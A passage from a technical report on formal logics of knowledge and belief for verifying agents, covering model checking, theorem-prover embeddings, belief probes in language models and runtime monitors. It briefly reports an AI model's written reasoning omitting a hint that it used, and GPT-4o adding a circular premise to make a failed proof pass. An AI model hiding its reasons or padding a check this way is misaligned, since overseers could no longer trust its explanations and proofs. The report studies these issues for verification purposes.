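Finkbeiner and Siber use this translation for requirements that a person be able to find out *why* something happened. In their main example, an applicant chooses a job to apply for, and a recruiter simultaneously chooses a preferred job and gender. The applicant gets an offer if both match. With α and β standing for attributes of the applicant, they define internal counterfactual explainability as:

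G(¬offer → ⋁ K_a((α ∧ β) ◇→ offer))

The symbol ⋁ means "for at least one choice of α and β". The formula φ ◇→ ψ means "if φ had been true, ψ might have been true". Its truth depends on the executions where φ is true that are most similar to the actual execution. One execution is at least as similar as another if every change it makes also appears in the other. Each agent can have its own similarity relation. For example, an agent's relation can exclude executions in which the applicant has a different gender, since the applicant can't act on an explanation based on gender.

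Suppose a woman applies for an IT job, but the recruiter wanted a woman for sales. If applicants see the recruiter's preference afterwards, she knows that applying for sales would have got her the offer. If they don't, for all she knows the recruiter wanted an accountant, so no single change would have worked in every case she considers possible. The requirement therefore fails in the second version, even though she has the same influence over the outcome in both.

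Finkbeiner and Siber also want a weaker requirement, under which the applicant only has to know that *some* change would have worked. Their formula is G(¬offer → K_a((⋁(α ∧ β)) ◇→ offer)). But their list of attributes includes negations, such as "not sales", so the "or" is true in every execution, including the actual one. The most similar execution is then the actual one, which has no offer, so the formula fails whenever an applicant is rejected. Moving the "or" outside the counterfactual but keeping it inside K, as in K_a ⋁((α ∧ β) ◇→ offer), gives the intended meaning.

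The translation shows that model checking for this logic is decidable on finite systems. It gives no practical tool, and its worst-case complexity is nonelementary. Finkbeiner, Frenkel and Siber (2025), in *An Information-Flow Perspective on Explainability Requirements*, did build a prototype, for a related logic in which an agent has to know the cause of an outcome:

G(ψ → ∃X K_a(X causes ψ))

X is a property of the agent's own sequence of actions. It describes the smallest changes to those actions that would have prevented ψ. Because ∃X comes before K_a, the cause must be the same in every execution that the agent considers possible. To check this, the prototype gives each K its own copy of the system's variables and requires the copy to follow the system's transitions and match the agent's observations so far.

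The main test was a Dutch auction, in which the price falls until someone bids and the first bidder wins. Suppose Bidder 1 bids at the third step and loses because Bidder 2 bid at the second. To explain the loss, Bidder 1 has to know how much earlier a bid would have been needed. The privacy requirement is that Bidder 1 never knows that Bidder 2 is bidding. The researchers compared three versions of the auction:

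| What bidders see about the others | Does a losing bidder know the cause? | Is Bidder 2's bid private? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | no | yes |
| All bids | yes | no |
| A signal when the first bid arrives | yes | yes with 3 to 5 bidders, no with 2 |

The signal tells a losing bidder when the winning bid came but not who made it. With only two bidders, a bidder who sees the signal without having bid knows that the other one did. With five bidders, each explainability check took 7 to 11 seconds, and no privacy check took more than about a second. The largest system tested, a coin-matching game with 12 players, had 4,096 transitions.

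Small changes to the rules can also make a system unexplainable. In Rock Paper Scissors, a player who loses with rock knows that the opponent played paper, so scissors would have won. A popular variant adds a well, which beats rock and scissors but loses to paper. In this variant, a player who loses with rock doesn't know whether scissors or paper would have won, so the requirement fails.

If a check of this kind fails, the agent's observations in the model are compatible with different causes. This can be fixed by showing the agent more, such as the signal in the auction. If the check passes, the observations determine the cause. But both logics assume perfect recall and, like all logics of this kind, logical omniscience. A real applicant might forget something or fail to draw the conclusion, so a pass does not show that anyone will understand the explanation.

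### Defining necessity inside a theorem prover

For combinations of operators that no specialized tool supports, an engineer can define the operators inside a general theorem prover. Provers such as Isabelle/HOL use higher-order logic (HOL), which can quantify over functions and properties as well as individuals. In HOL, we can represent a modal formula as a function that takes a world and returns "true" or "false". The operators then need only ordinary definitions:

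- (φ → ψ) at w means: if φ(w), then ψ(w).
- (□φ) at w means: ∀v(R(w, v) → φ(v)).
- φ is valid if ∀w φ(w).

K_a and O are defined like □, but each has its own accessibility relation, so one formula can contain all of them. To give an operator axiom T, we add the premise ∀w R(w, w) for its relation R.

The first section derived ok → K_agent backup from two premises using the distribution axiom. With these definitions, the prover doesn't need that axiom:

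1. ok → backup is valid (premise)
2. ok → K_agent ok is valid (premise)
3. Take any world w where ok is true, and any world v with R_agent(w, v).
4. ok is true at v (from 2, by the definition of K)
5. backup is true at v (from 1 and 4)
6. K_agent backup is true at w (from 5, since v could be any accessible world)

Quantifiers are just as easy to define, but under the simplest definition, where ∀x ranges over the same objects at every world, ∀x □φ implies □∀x φ. Suppose every file that exists now has a backup in every accessible world. It shouldn't follow that every file in those worlds has a backup, because users may create new files. To block the inference, the engineer has to add a predicate for which files exist at each world and restrict the quantifier to those files.

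These definitions are a shallow embedding, in which a formula is a function on worlds. In a deep embedding, a formula is a data structure, such as "K, applied to agent a and the formula backup", and a separate function computes whether it is true at a world. Shallow embeddings are usually easier for automated provers, because they contain only quantifiers and functions. But a shallow embedding doesn't allow proofs by induction on the structure of formulas, such as the proof that bisimulation preserves the truth of every modal formula. It also can't express that a formula has no nested knowledge operators, because a function on worlds doesn't record the formula's syntax.

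A faithfulness proof shows that a formula is valid in the original logic if and only if its translation is a theorem of HOL. The prover therefore can't prove the translation of an invalid formula, and the translation of every valid formula has a proof, though the prover may not find it. A faithfulness proof doesn't show that the engineer chose the right logic or true premises. In 2025, Christoph Benzmüller published a method for setting up deep and shallow embeddings side by side, so that the prover itself can verify that they agree.

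### LogiKEy and modal collapse

Benzmüller, Xavier Parent and Leendert van der Torre developed this technique into LogiKEy, a method for legal and ethical reasoning that they described in 2020. The user embeds one or more logics, writes a theory in them, such as part of a regulation, and then applies the theory to particular cases. At each stage, automated provers search for proofs and the program Nitpick searches for small countermodels. If a result is absurd, the user can change the theory or replace the logic.

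One example comes from the European Union's data protection law. Companies must process personal data lawfully, and if they process it unlawfully, they must erase it. If we add a duty to keep lawfully processed data and the fact that a company processed data unlawfully, the set of statements has the same form as Chisholm's paradox. It is therefore contradictory in standard deontic logic but not in dyadic deontic logic. Lawniczak's analysis of the AI Act used the same method.

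The best-known test of these embeddings is Kurt Gödel's ontological argument, which derives the necessary existence of a God-like being from axioms about "positive" properties. In 1987, Jordan Howard Sobel showed that the axioms also imply φ → □φ for every φ, so that everything true is necessarily true. Philosophers call this modal collapse. The argument uses the notion of an essence, a property of a being that necessarily entails all its other properties:

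1. Suppose that φ is true and that g is a God-like being.
2. Then g has the property of being such that φ is true.
3. Being God-like is g's essence, so necessarily every God-like being has that property.
4. Necessarily, there is a God-like being.
5. Therefore φ is necessarily true.

Starting in 2013, Benzmüller and Bruno Woltzenlogel Paleo checked the argument with automated provers. The provers confirmed the collapse for Dana Scott's version. One of them, LEO-II, also discovered that the axioms in Gödel's own manuscript, which differ slightly from Scott's, are inconsistent.

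An engineer can run the same tests on a specification. After proving the properties the system is supposed to satisfy, the engineer should also have the prover try to derive a contradiction, and then φ → □φ for all φ, which is called modal collapse. If the collapse follows, no world can access any world but itself, and the operator adds nothing to the requirement. For knowledge, the corresponding formula is φ → K_agent φ. If it were provable, the agent would know everything that is true, so delete → K_agent backup would be equivalent to delete → backup. The collapse holds in any theory that has only one-world models, as one of Lawniczak's encodings did.

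If the prover can't find a proof, the next step is to look for a countermodel. Without the premise that an "ok" report implies a backup, Nitpick can refute ok → K_agent backup with only two worlds, such as w1 and w4. If Nitpick finds no countermodel, the formula may still be invalid, because the only countermodels might be infinite or too large for the search.

### Changing the logic when checking a language model

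In January 2026, *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* used LogiKEy to test how the choice of logic affects the checking of language models' reasoning. Each of its 103 test cases has premises, a conclusion and an explanation of why the conclusion follows. Forty-seven cases use reasoning typical of bioethics, and the others cover areas such as common sense and the meaning of "must" and "may". A language model translates each case into logic. After a check for syntax errors and contradictions, Isabelle tries to prove the conclusion. If the proof fails, the model uses the failed step to revise the explanation, up to three times.

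The study compared first-order logic with standard deontic logic (KD) and two versions of dyadic deontic logic. In KD, "you are obliged to submit the assignment" implies "you are permitted to submit it", whereas first-order logic needs an extra premise to derive this. GPT-4o with KD had the best result, 80 of the 103 cases (77.67%), and KD also needed the fewest revisions. Both language models, GPT-4o and an early DeepSeek model, did poorly overall with first-order logic, although it led to fewer syntax errors than the dyadic logics and worked best for common-sense reasoning. Both models are now well behind the state of the art, so newer ones might make fewer syntax errors and change the ranking.

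A success in this study means that the model eventually produced an explanation from which Isabelle could derive the conclusion, whether or not the explanation is true. In the treatment case from an earlier section, a confused patient refuses a simple treatment that would save their life, and the conclusion is that you ought to give it. The first proof with KD failed, so GPT-4o added a rule that if the life-saving benefit is the main consideration and the reason against treatment no longer applies, you ought to give the treatment. This rule completes the proof by assuming almost exactly what the explanation was supposed to establish. The consistency check can't detect this, because a premise that assumes the conclusion need not contradict anything. Someone therefore has to read the premises that the model adds after a failed proof and decide whether they would have accepted those premises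 before seeing the conclusion.

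## What belief and knowledge refer to in agent programs and neural networks

A proof that uses the premise "the file agent believes that there is a backup" says something about a real agent only if we can find out when the premise is true. Until now, the agent's local state and an accessibility relation have settled this by definition. A programmer might look for a record in the agent's memory instead, and a user might go by what the agent does. K and B can therefore stand for several things:

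- **Ascribed** knowledge or belief is what an ideal reasoner could infer from the agent's local state.
- A **stored** belief is a record in the agent's memory that its program treats as true.
- An **acted-on** belief is one that we have to attribute to the agent in order to predict its behaviour.

All three can differ at once. Suppose the file agent received an "ok" report on Monday and a notice on Tuesday that the service had lost all backups made before that day. The program saved the record "backup" on Monday, and it has no rule for handling notices. It also asks the user to confirm every deletion.

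| Reading | The agent's view on Tuesday | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ascribed | There is no backup | This follows from the two messages, if notices are always true |
| Stored | There is a backup | Nothing has removed Monday's record |
| Acted on | There may or may not be a backup | It asks for confirmation, as a careful agent would if it were unsure |

If the user confirms and the agent deletes the file, delete → K_agent backup fails, but the same requirement with a stored belief passes. The appropriate reading depends on the purpose of the requirement. A secrecy requirement needs the ascribed reading, because an intruder may draw the conclusion later. Checking whether a program consults its records before it acts requires the stored reading. A rule against deception usually concerns what the system itself takes to be true, so neither an ideal reasoner's conclusions nor an unused record is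 enough.

### Agent programs with a belief store

Beliefs are easy to find in a belief–desire–intention (BDI) program, which stores a list of facts it currently takes to be true, a list of goals and a library of plans. *Verification of Logical Consistency in Robotic Reasoning* (Qu and Veres, 2018) describes the usual format, in which each plan has a trigger, a context and a list of actions. For the file agent, the trigger could be "disk full", the context "backup" and the action "delete". When the disk is full, the program carries out the plan if "backup" is in its belief store. New beliefs come from sensors, messages or the program's own notes to itself. The program's intentions are the plans it has committed to.

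AJPF (Agent Java PathFinder), which Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and colleagues developed, checks requirements on such programs. It runs the program's own code and explores the choices the program can make and the inputs a modelled environment can send it. To evaluate B(agent, backup) in a given state, it queries the agent's belief store for "backup". The requirement G(delete → B(agent, backup)) holds if this query succeeds in every state where the agent deletes.

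This operator obeys few of the laws of belief from the first section. If the store contains "ok" and the programmer never wrote a rule that leads from "ok" to "backup", B(agent, ok) is true and B(agent, backup) is false, however obvious the inference is to a human reader. Some agent languages apply rules during a query, but only the rules in the program. The store might also contain both "backup" and "no backup" if two sensors disagree, which violates axiom D. Logical omniscience is therefore not a problem here, but a derivation that uses the distribution axiom does not establish anything about the program.

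The formula inside B must be a fact that the agent's belief store could contain. An engineer can write F B(agent, backup), which means that the agent will at some time believe there is a backup. The engineer cannot write B(agent, F backup), because the checker evaluates F by following executions into the future, and a belief store only lists present facts. The programmer could have the agent store the fact "backup_promised", but AJPF would treat this as an arbitrary name with no connection to later backups.

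Stored belief is much easier to check than the operators in the previous sections. Whether an agent holds a belief depends only on what its store contains in the current state, so G(delete → B(agent, backup)) is an ordinary state invariant. A tool can check each state separately, and it can merge states safely as long as it treats the contents of the store as basic facts.

In 2017, Maryam Kamali, Dennis and colleagues used AJPF to check the code of cars in a convoy. One requirement was that a car that wants to join must not change lanes until it believes that the leader has agreed. A car could satisfy this requirement even if the leader had never agreed, for instance if someone forged the message. To rule out such cases, an engineer also has to show that the car receives an agreement only when the leader has sent one. Checking the agents' code did not scale to the whole convoy, so the researchers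 combined it with a separate check of a simplified model of the full system.

A belief store can also be inconsistent with the program's own rules. Qu and Veres give the example of an unmanned vehicle that hits an obstacle because it wrongly believes that every way around it would cause more damage. They represent the robot's beliefs as variables that are true, false or unknown. Each rule sets a variable to true or false when its condition is true, and all rules whose conditions are true apply at the same moment. For the file agent, the rules could be "if the report reads ok, there is a backup" and "if a loss notice has arrived, there is no backup". On Tuesday, both apply and set the same variable to opposite values. Qu and Veres turn the rules into a transition system and use MCMAS to look for such conflicts, either while engineers design the robot or while it is running. They leave resolving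 conflicts to other methods, such as gathering more sensor data.

They also require that a robot in a safety-critical situation take no action that could break its rules under any combination of the perceptions it is still unsure about. This amounts to a knowledge requirement on the contents of the store, because the combinations are the accessible worlds and the robot may act only if its rules hold in all of them. Ten undecided perceptions give 1,024 combinations, so the checker uses decision diagrams instead of checking each one.

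### Verifying agents that are neural networks

A neural network has no belief store to query. One that controls a robot usually takes in numbers from sensors and returns an action. If it has a memory, it also passes a list of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) checks such agents against formulas of linear temporal logic, which uses operators like G ("always") and F ("eventually"). The basic statements in these formulas are linear inequalities about the environment, such as "the pole leans by at most 6 degrees".

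If a formula concerns a fixed number of steps, the problem is decidable. With unlimited operators such as G it is undecidable in general, so the tool may return "unknown". It begins with a quick estimate of the range of values that each number can take after each step. If that is not enough, it encodes the exact behaviour of the network and the environment as constraints for an optimization program. Their example of a tiny network shows why both are useful. It has two inputs between 0 and 1, and an output z that starts at 0:

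z_new = max(0, max(0, x₂ − x₁) − (x₁ + x₂) + z_old)

The quick estimate treats the two middle terms as independent. Its upper bounds on z after one, two and three steps are 1, 2 and 3, so it can't establish that z ≤ 2 after three steps. But x₂ − x₁ is never greater than x₁ + x₂, so z stays at 0 forever, and the exact encoding confirms that z ≤ 2.

For requirements with G, the tool searches for an inductive invariant. For requirements with F, it searches for a "lasso", an execution that returns to an earlier state without having satisfied the formula and so could repeat forever. Hosseini and colleagues tested the invariant search on a cart that has to keep a pole upright. A network with two recurrent layers of 16 units satisfied the requirement indefinitely for all four limits on the angle, and no check took more than 12 seconds. A network with one such layer failed all four checks, each of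 which took under three seconds. For a single layer of 32 units, two of the four checks exceeded the 10,000-second time limit.

In another test, a network with two layers of 32 units had to keep a spacecraft's angle within a limit after a given number of steps. For ten steps, the new method took 396 to 553 seconds, while an earlier method by Hosseini and Lomuscio took 1,392 to 2,241. That makes the new method about four times faster, though Hosseini and colleagues describe the improvement at larger numbers of steps as around an order of magnitude. The networks are tiny compared with language models, which have billions of parameters.

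The logic has no knowledge operator K or belief operator B. Adding K requires an accessibility relation, and the obvious choice is to relate states in which the agent has the same hidden state and current observation. For a fixed number of steps, one could test a requirement such as G(accelerate → K_agent clear) by encoding two executions at once. The constraints would require the agent's hidden state and observation to be the same in both, the agent to accelerate in one, and the road not to be clear in the other. Any solution would be a counterexample. Like an inductive invariant, the quick estimate may include unreachable states, so it would be unsafe for secrecy requirements.

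Many requirements don't need this extra work. The networks in this method are deterministic, so the hidden state and the current observation together determine the action. The knowledge of preconditions principle then makes G(accelerate → K_agent clear) equivalent to G(accelerate → clear), which has no K operator.

This equivalence also suggests that the accessibility relation attributes too much knowledge to the network. Hidden states are lists of real numbers, and two that differ only in the ninth decimal place count as different. The agent therefore "knows" anything that one could work out from the ninth decimal place, even if that difference has no effect on what it does. An engineer might prefer to treat hidden states as indistinguishable if they differ by at most 0.1, but then the relation is no longer an equivalence relation. Suppose that the hidden state is a single number with possible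 values 0.50, 0.58 and 0.66, and that φ is true for the first two only. At 0.50, the agent can't rule out 0.58, so it knows φ. At 0.58, it can't rule out 0.66, so it doesn't know φ. At 0.50 the agent therefore knows φ without knowing that it knows φ, which violates axiom 4.

For B, the engineer would also need a ranking of environments by plausibility. The method doesn't provide one because it treats everything the environment might do as simply possible.

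*An Epistemic Approach to the Formal Specification of Statistical Machine Learning* (Kawamoto, 2020) does use K in requirements on neural networks and other classifiers, but to describe what the testers know rather than what the classifier knows. Each world is a dataset that could be used to test the classifier, and a basic formula might mean that the classifier misses at most 5% of the pedestrians in that dataset. K_a φ means that φ holds for every dataset that the testers can't tell apart from the present one, given their powers of observation a. Checking a formula without K takes time proportional to the number of examples in the dataset, but Kawamoto leaves methods for checking the full logic to future work.

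Another line of work builds the operators into the network. *Modal Logic Neural Networks* (2025) allows constraints with K_a, B_a and □, and the network can learn the accessibility relation during training. *Differentiable Modal Logic for Multi-Agent Diagnosis, Orchestration and Communication* (2026) uses learned relations to decide how much weight to give an agent's reports. A learned relation may not be reflexive, as axiom T requires, so reflexivity has to be checked after training before the operator can be called knowledge.

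### Looking for beliefs in language models

The ascribed reading can be applied to a language model, but it leaves out most of what people mean by the model's knowledge. A standard chat model carries nothing from one turn to the next except the text so far and values computed from it, so this text is its local state. Facts it learned in training are in its weights, which are the same in every execution. The model therefore knows that Paris is the capital of France, by the clause for K, if the engineer has included only worlds where this is true, whether or not the model would give that answer. To find out what the model itself takes to be true, we have to examine its outputs or its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text.

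One common tool is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict from the activations whether a statement is true. In October 2026, Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, compared a probe with three other signals that researchers use to measure a model's confidence. The models answered short factual questions, and then the user asked again, agreed, disagreed or suggested an answer. Tran trained the probe to recognize correct answers at the first turn and left it unchanged afterwards. On the model Qwen2.5-7B, the signals moved in different directions in the same conversations:

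| Signal | How Tran measured it | What happened after the user's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | The model gives a number | It fell as the conversation went on, even if accuracy did not |
| Sequence likelihood | The average probability of the words in the answer | It often rose at the same turns |
| P(True) | The probability that the model calls its own answer true | It hardly moved, unless the user suggested a wrong answer |
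| Probe | A classifier reads the activations during the answer | It rose for wrong answers that the model kept and for answers that it corrected |

The model kept 81 wrong answers when the user asked again, and the probe's reading rose on 79 of the 80 different questions involved. It should not have risen on repeated mistakes if the probe tracked truth, so Tran concludes that on this model the probe tracks whether the model keeps an answer. Further requests corrected two of the 81 errors and a fresh chat corrected none, while suggesting the right answer corrected 75% to 95%, depending on the wording.

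The result about the probe is less general than the one about the signals. On questions that Tran hadn't used to train the probe, the pattern held for Qwen2.5-7B, and for Llama-3-8B after Tran cleaned up its answers, but not for four other models. All the evidence is correlational, and these models are far behind the current state of the art.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) applies truth probes to models that play people from other eras, and cautions that the probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is. A second probe, which separates what people of an era believed from other falsehoods, pointed in a direction in activation space almost unrelated to the first. An engineer who wants to label a state "believes p" would have to choose between these directions based on whether B describes the model or the character it plays.

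It also matters when a model is asked about its beliefs. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026), a model secretly chooses an item and then talks about it with a partner. After every turn, the researchers ask which item the model has chosen, using a copy of the conversation so that the original is undisturbed, and measure how much the answers change. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) objects that such answers show only what the model favours when asked, and are not evidence of an earlier commitment. If the model never settled on an item, it might pick one that fits the conversation each time someone asks, and its answers would change without any belief having changed. In this report's notation, a question at step 10 might tell us about B_model at step 10, but not about what the model believed at step 1.

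Asking the model to explain itself doesn't avoid these problems. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints into multiple-choice questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint to choose its answer, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. So a model may act on a belief that its reasoning never mentions. Models can also confuse belief with fact when they answer questions about other people. Also in 2025, Mirac Suzgun and colleagues found that GPT-4o correctly confirmed that a user held a stated belief in 98.2% of cases when the belief was true, but in only 64.4% when it was false. Newer models may do better on both tests.

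### Belief as a useful description of behaviour

Many philosophers think looking for a stored belief is the wrong approach. According to interpretationists, a system believes p if the hypothesis that it is rational and believes p predicts its actions well enough. On this view, it doesn't matter whether any particular set of activations encodes p.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, September 2026) turned this idea into a test. For each of 500 cases in three areas, Smolin and Wilder asked a model 16 different questions about the same unknown fact. In the medical area, for example, the fact was whether a patient has chronic kidney disease. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to accept a bet at given odds. They then assumed that a single number z between 0 and 1 underlies all 16 answers, estimated it from some of the answers,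 and used it to predict the rest.

A single hidden number, z, can encode any pattern of behaviour if the rule for decoding it is complicated enough. The researchers therefore required a simple rule, under which the model's probability of choosing an action either steadily rises or steadily falls as z increases. For the most capable models, this rule predicted the remaining answers well. When one of two cases should have ranked above the other, the predictions ordered them correctly 80% to 95% of the time. Allowing two hidden numbers or a more flexible rule didn't detectably improve the predictions. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models.

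Smolin and Wilder also tested instructions that should be equivalent. Acting if the probability exceeds 33%, treating a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, and accepting a bet at 2:1 odds all lead to the same decisions for someone who maximizes expected value. When they estimated the rule from two of these wordings and applied it to the third, or moved to a new area, predictions for the best models stayed accurate.

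This makes it less likely that Tran's findings apply to the best current models. Tran tested small, older models, and Smolin and Wilder also find that weak models are hard to describe as having beliefs. However, Smolin and Wilder's main test varies the question, while Tran varied what the user said in reply. A model could give consistent answers to 16 questions and still abandon its view as soon as someone disagrees. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a way to measure this, using conditional probabilities to estimate how stable a belief is. It then compares pairs of beliefs that the model considers equally likely but that differ in stability, to see which change more over several rounds.

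Even if a model has a well-behaved z, we have to choose a threshold before we can write B_agent backup in a formula, and this breaks the law that an agent believes the conjunction of its beliefs. Suppose "believes" means a probability of at least 90%, and the agent gives each of 20 files an independent 95% chance of having a backup. It then believes of each file that it has a backup. But the probability that all 20 have one is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so it doesn't believe that they all do. Under the clause for B in the first section, that belief would follow from the other 20. If the requirement is about risk, it is better to write the probability into it, as in "delete only if the probability of a backup is at least 99%".

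We also have to specify whose belief we mean. Smolin and Wilder let a model reason, then made several copies and questioned each one separately. They found that beliefs changed meaningfully during reasoning, so a running instance may hold a belief that the underlying model does not. The subscript in B_agent should therefore refer to a particular instance at a particular moment.

### What would justify the label "believes p"

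A linear probe makes belief easy to write into a formula, because its output is positive exactly when a weighted sum of activations exceeds a threshold. This condition is a linear inequality, and Hosseini and colleagues note that their logic could include facts about hidden states if required. So for a small network, one could in principle prove G(delete → probe_backup), which means that the backup probe is positive whenever the system deletes. The proof would show that the inequality holds in those cases, but further evidence would be needed to show that the probe detects belief.

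Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed four conditions in 2024 that a representation in a language model should meet to count as belief-like. Applied to the file agent, they come to the following:

- **Accuracy:** the probe is usually right about whether there is a backup. We should test this where we know the answer.
- **Coherence:** if it says "yes" to "there is a backup", it says "no" to "there is no backup".
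- **Uniformity:** the same probe works for other files, other wordings and other kinds of conversation. Tran's probe failed this condition on most of the models.
- **Use:** the agent relies on the representation when it decides what to do. If researchers change the activations so that the probe says "no", the agent should stop deleting.

The last condition matters most for requirements on actions, and an observational study can't establish it. Tran didn't change any activations but describes two studies that did. In one, by Kumaran, changing activations along a direction linked to stated confidence affected how often models declined to answer. In the other, by Miao and Ungar, that direction was almost unrelated to the one used by a probe for accuracy. A probe could therefore be accurate and still read something that has no effect on whether the model acts.

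An interpretationist can reply that the first three conditions are too strict if behaviour is already predictable. This is a good reply if the aim is to understand a model or choose between models, but it is weaker in verification, where G(delete → B_agent backup) has to hold in *every* reachable state. Predictions that are good on average over 500 cases per area can still be wrong in some cases, and an attacker may look for those. A requirement based on acted-on belief therefore needs a statistical claim with an error rate and a description of the cases it covers, instead of a "yes" or "no" from a model checker.

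### Two proposals that avoid the network's beliefs

Some recent work checks explicit records kept outside the network. *Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, May 2026) presents a program that monitors long conversations. A language model, the Interpreter, translates each message into operations such as "observe", "hypothesize" and "revise". An ordinary program then updates a map of who has claimed what, which claims still stand, and which other claims each one rests on. The program counts the assistant's next message as grounded only after following the recorded links from its claim and confirming that every claim along the way still stands.

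Suppose the file agent concludes that there is a backup, based on the "ok" report and the assumption that reports are never stale. If the user later says that reports can be stale, the Interpreter should mark the assumption as abandoned. The claim that there is a backup then loses its support, and the program flags a message that relies on it. He et al. prove that, when someone withdraws a premise, the program finds exactly the claims with a recorded path to it. The check takes time proportional to the size of the map.

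These guarantees concern only the map, so if the Interpreter misses the user's correction, the old claim still counts as grounded. The check tests whether a conclusion's recorded premises still stand, not whether the conclusion follows from them. The map includes a plausibility model of the kind used for B, but the check follows the links without evaluating K or B at any world. A grounded claim is therefore closest to a stored belief that the conversation has not undermined.

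The experiments provide some evidence about the Interpreter. On a benchmark where new facts replace 35% to 40% of the old ones, accuracy on simple questions rose from 0.46–0.95 to 0.94–0.98 across five models. In that test, the program received the updates in structured form, so Interpreter errors could not affect the results. When GPT-4o had to extract every update from the raw text, the system still did better than a standard method that retrieves relevant passages. He and colleagues chose this approach partly because verifying the network itself is hard. For one simplified kind of transformer, the type of network behind most language models, even deciding whether it accepts any input is EXPSPACE-complete.

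Epi-Logic deals with a different failure, in which an agent reasons correctly within a set of assumptions that no longer applies. Wetzk (2026), in *Epi-Logic*, proposes in September 2026 that developers write these assumptions down as a "schema" with five parts. For the file agent, it might look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Variables | The latest report and its age |
| Expectations | A new report arrives every night |
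| Validity conditions | The latest report is less than 24 hours old, and the service still runs the version that the developers tested |
| Axioms, which the agent must never violate | Never delete the only copy of a file |
| Metadata | When someone last validated the schema, and which schemas could replace it |

A separate monitor checks the validity conditions while the agent runs. If one fails, the monitor reduces the agent's autonomy or switches to another schema that has already been validated. At least one of the monitor's sources must be independent of the agent, since an agent with outdated assumptions might pass them on in its reports.

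In the three-world model, K_agent backup depended on the assumption that reports are never stale. Epi-Logic would turn that assumption into a condition the monitor can test, such as a limit on the report's age. Wetzk distinguishes the time when someone validated a piece of knowledge from the time when the agent acts on it. A backup that existed at validation may no longer exist when the agent acts.

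The framework applies only if developers can write down the assumptions. Wetzk doesn't claim to reconstruct the assumptions hidden in a model's weights, and leaves open whether models have beliefs at all. If the language model inside the file agent has learned to trust old reports, the schema doesn't record this, and the monitor can respond only if one of its written conditions fails. It is also unknown how well the monitor would work, because the paper proposes eight hypotheses and a design for testing them but reports no experiments.

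## From a verified model to the running system

A model checker shows only whether the model meets a requirement. If the model includes everything the real system can do, a requirement about plain facts, such as G(delete → backup), that holds in the model also holds in the system. Requirements about knowledge are harder to transfer, because adding a behaviour to a model can remove knowledge and leaving one out can create it.

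### Models with too many or too few behaviours

Few models match a system exactly. Bollig distinguishes white-box models, which accurately reflect the implementation, from grey-box models, which leave details open, for example because the environment is unpredictable. A grey-box model may contain executions that cannot happen in reality. Other models omit executions that can happen, as the three-world model does if reports can be stale.

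Suppose that the model contains every state the system can reach, and perhaps some others, and that it gives each agent the right local state in each. Let φ be a plain fact:

1. Suppose that K_a φ is true in the model at a state s that the system can reach.
2. Let t be any state that the system can reach and in which a has the same local state as in s.
3. The model also contains t, so φ is true at t.
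4. Since t could be any such state, K_a φ is true at s in the system.

If the model instead has too few states, the same proof works with "model" and "system" swapped. Whatever agent a knows in the system at a shared state, it also knows in the model. So if a doesn't know φ in the model, it doesn't know φ in the system.

| Verdict at a state that both share | Model with extra behaviours | Model with missing behaviours |
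|---|---|---|
| a knows φ | reliable | may be wrong |
| a does not know φ | may be wrong | reliable |

Under perfect recall, the proof is the same with histories in place of states.

A model that leaves out states can be used to check a secrecy requirement that begins with G only if it also includes every observation that the agent can make in the real system. Suppose that the file agent must never know that there is a backup, and the model contains only w2 and w3. No report arrives in either world, so G ¬K_agent backup passes. But the real system also reaches w1, where the agent learns from the "ok" report that there is a backup.

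The rule extends to K_a K_b φ, but not to K_a ¬K_b φ, because extra behaviours make ¬K_b φ easier to satisfy and the outer K_a harder. For such formulas the model has to match the system in both directions, for instance through a bisimulation like the one Al-Bataineh and van der Meyden proved for the dining cryptographers. An engineer who has to show that the agent knows about the backup and that an intruder doesn't can also use two approximate models, one for each requirement.

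### When a correct implementation reveals a secret

Developers often verify a specification that leaves some choices open and then write a program that settles them. The program is a refinement of the specification if it has only behaviours that the specification allows, so requirements that an agent know a plain fact still hold. Alur, Černý and Zdancewic note in *Preserving Secrecy under Refinement* that such refinement preserves every property expressible in linear temporal logic, but not secrecy.

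Suppose the secret is that a backup exists, and the overseer sees nothing. When w1, w2 and w3 are all possible, the overseer doesn't know whether there is a backup, since w3 has none. The developers then write a service that always makes a backup and delivers the report before the agent starts, which leaves only w1. The specification allows w1, so the program is a correct refinement, and it makes the files safer. But "backup" is now true in every reachable state, so the overseer knows it and G ¬K_overseer backup fails.

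A program can also leak a secret if something visible depends on it. If the specification says only that a status light is green or red, a developer may make it green exactly when there is a backup. This is the usual form of the refinement paradox, for which Morgan's *The Shadow Knows* (2006) cites a 1988 paper by Jacob. *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* (2009) suggests that "paradox" may be an overstatement, because refinement is meant to preserve the properties that a specification describes, not properties of the specification itself. What an observer can't infer is arguably a property of the specification itself, because it depends on everything the specification allows.

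Morgan's solution is to accept fewer refinements. Besides the visible and hidden variables, his semantics tracks a "shadow", the set of values that the hidden variable could have, given what the observer has seen. Each outcome of the program must match an outcome of the specification with the same visible and hidden values, and its shadow must include everything in the specification's shadow. In the example with the light:

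| Version | Is there a backup? | Shadow | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification: backup and light both left open | yes or no | {yes, no} | – |
| Light always green | yes or no | {yes, no} | yes |
| Light green exactly when there is a backup | yes or no | {yes} or {no} | no |
| Always a backup | yes | {yes} | no |

Morgan (2007), in the longer version of *The Shadow Knows*, shows that this approach also determines how much the observer has to remember. Can a program show a secret on a display and then safely wipe it? Suppose that the program afterwards shows an arbitrary value:

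1. The program shows the secret, wipes the display and then shows any value.
2. This is equivalent to showing the secret and then any value, since the last step overwrites the display anyway.
3. "Show any value" can be refined to "leave the display alone".
4. The resulting program shows the secret and leaves it there.

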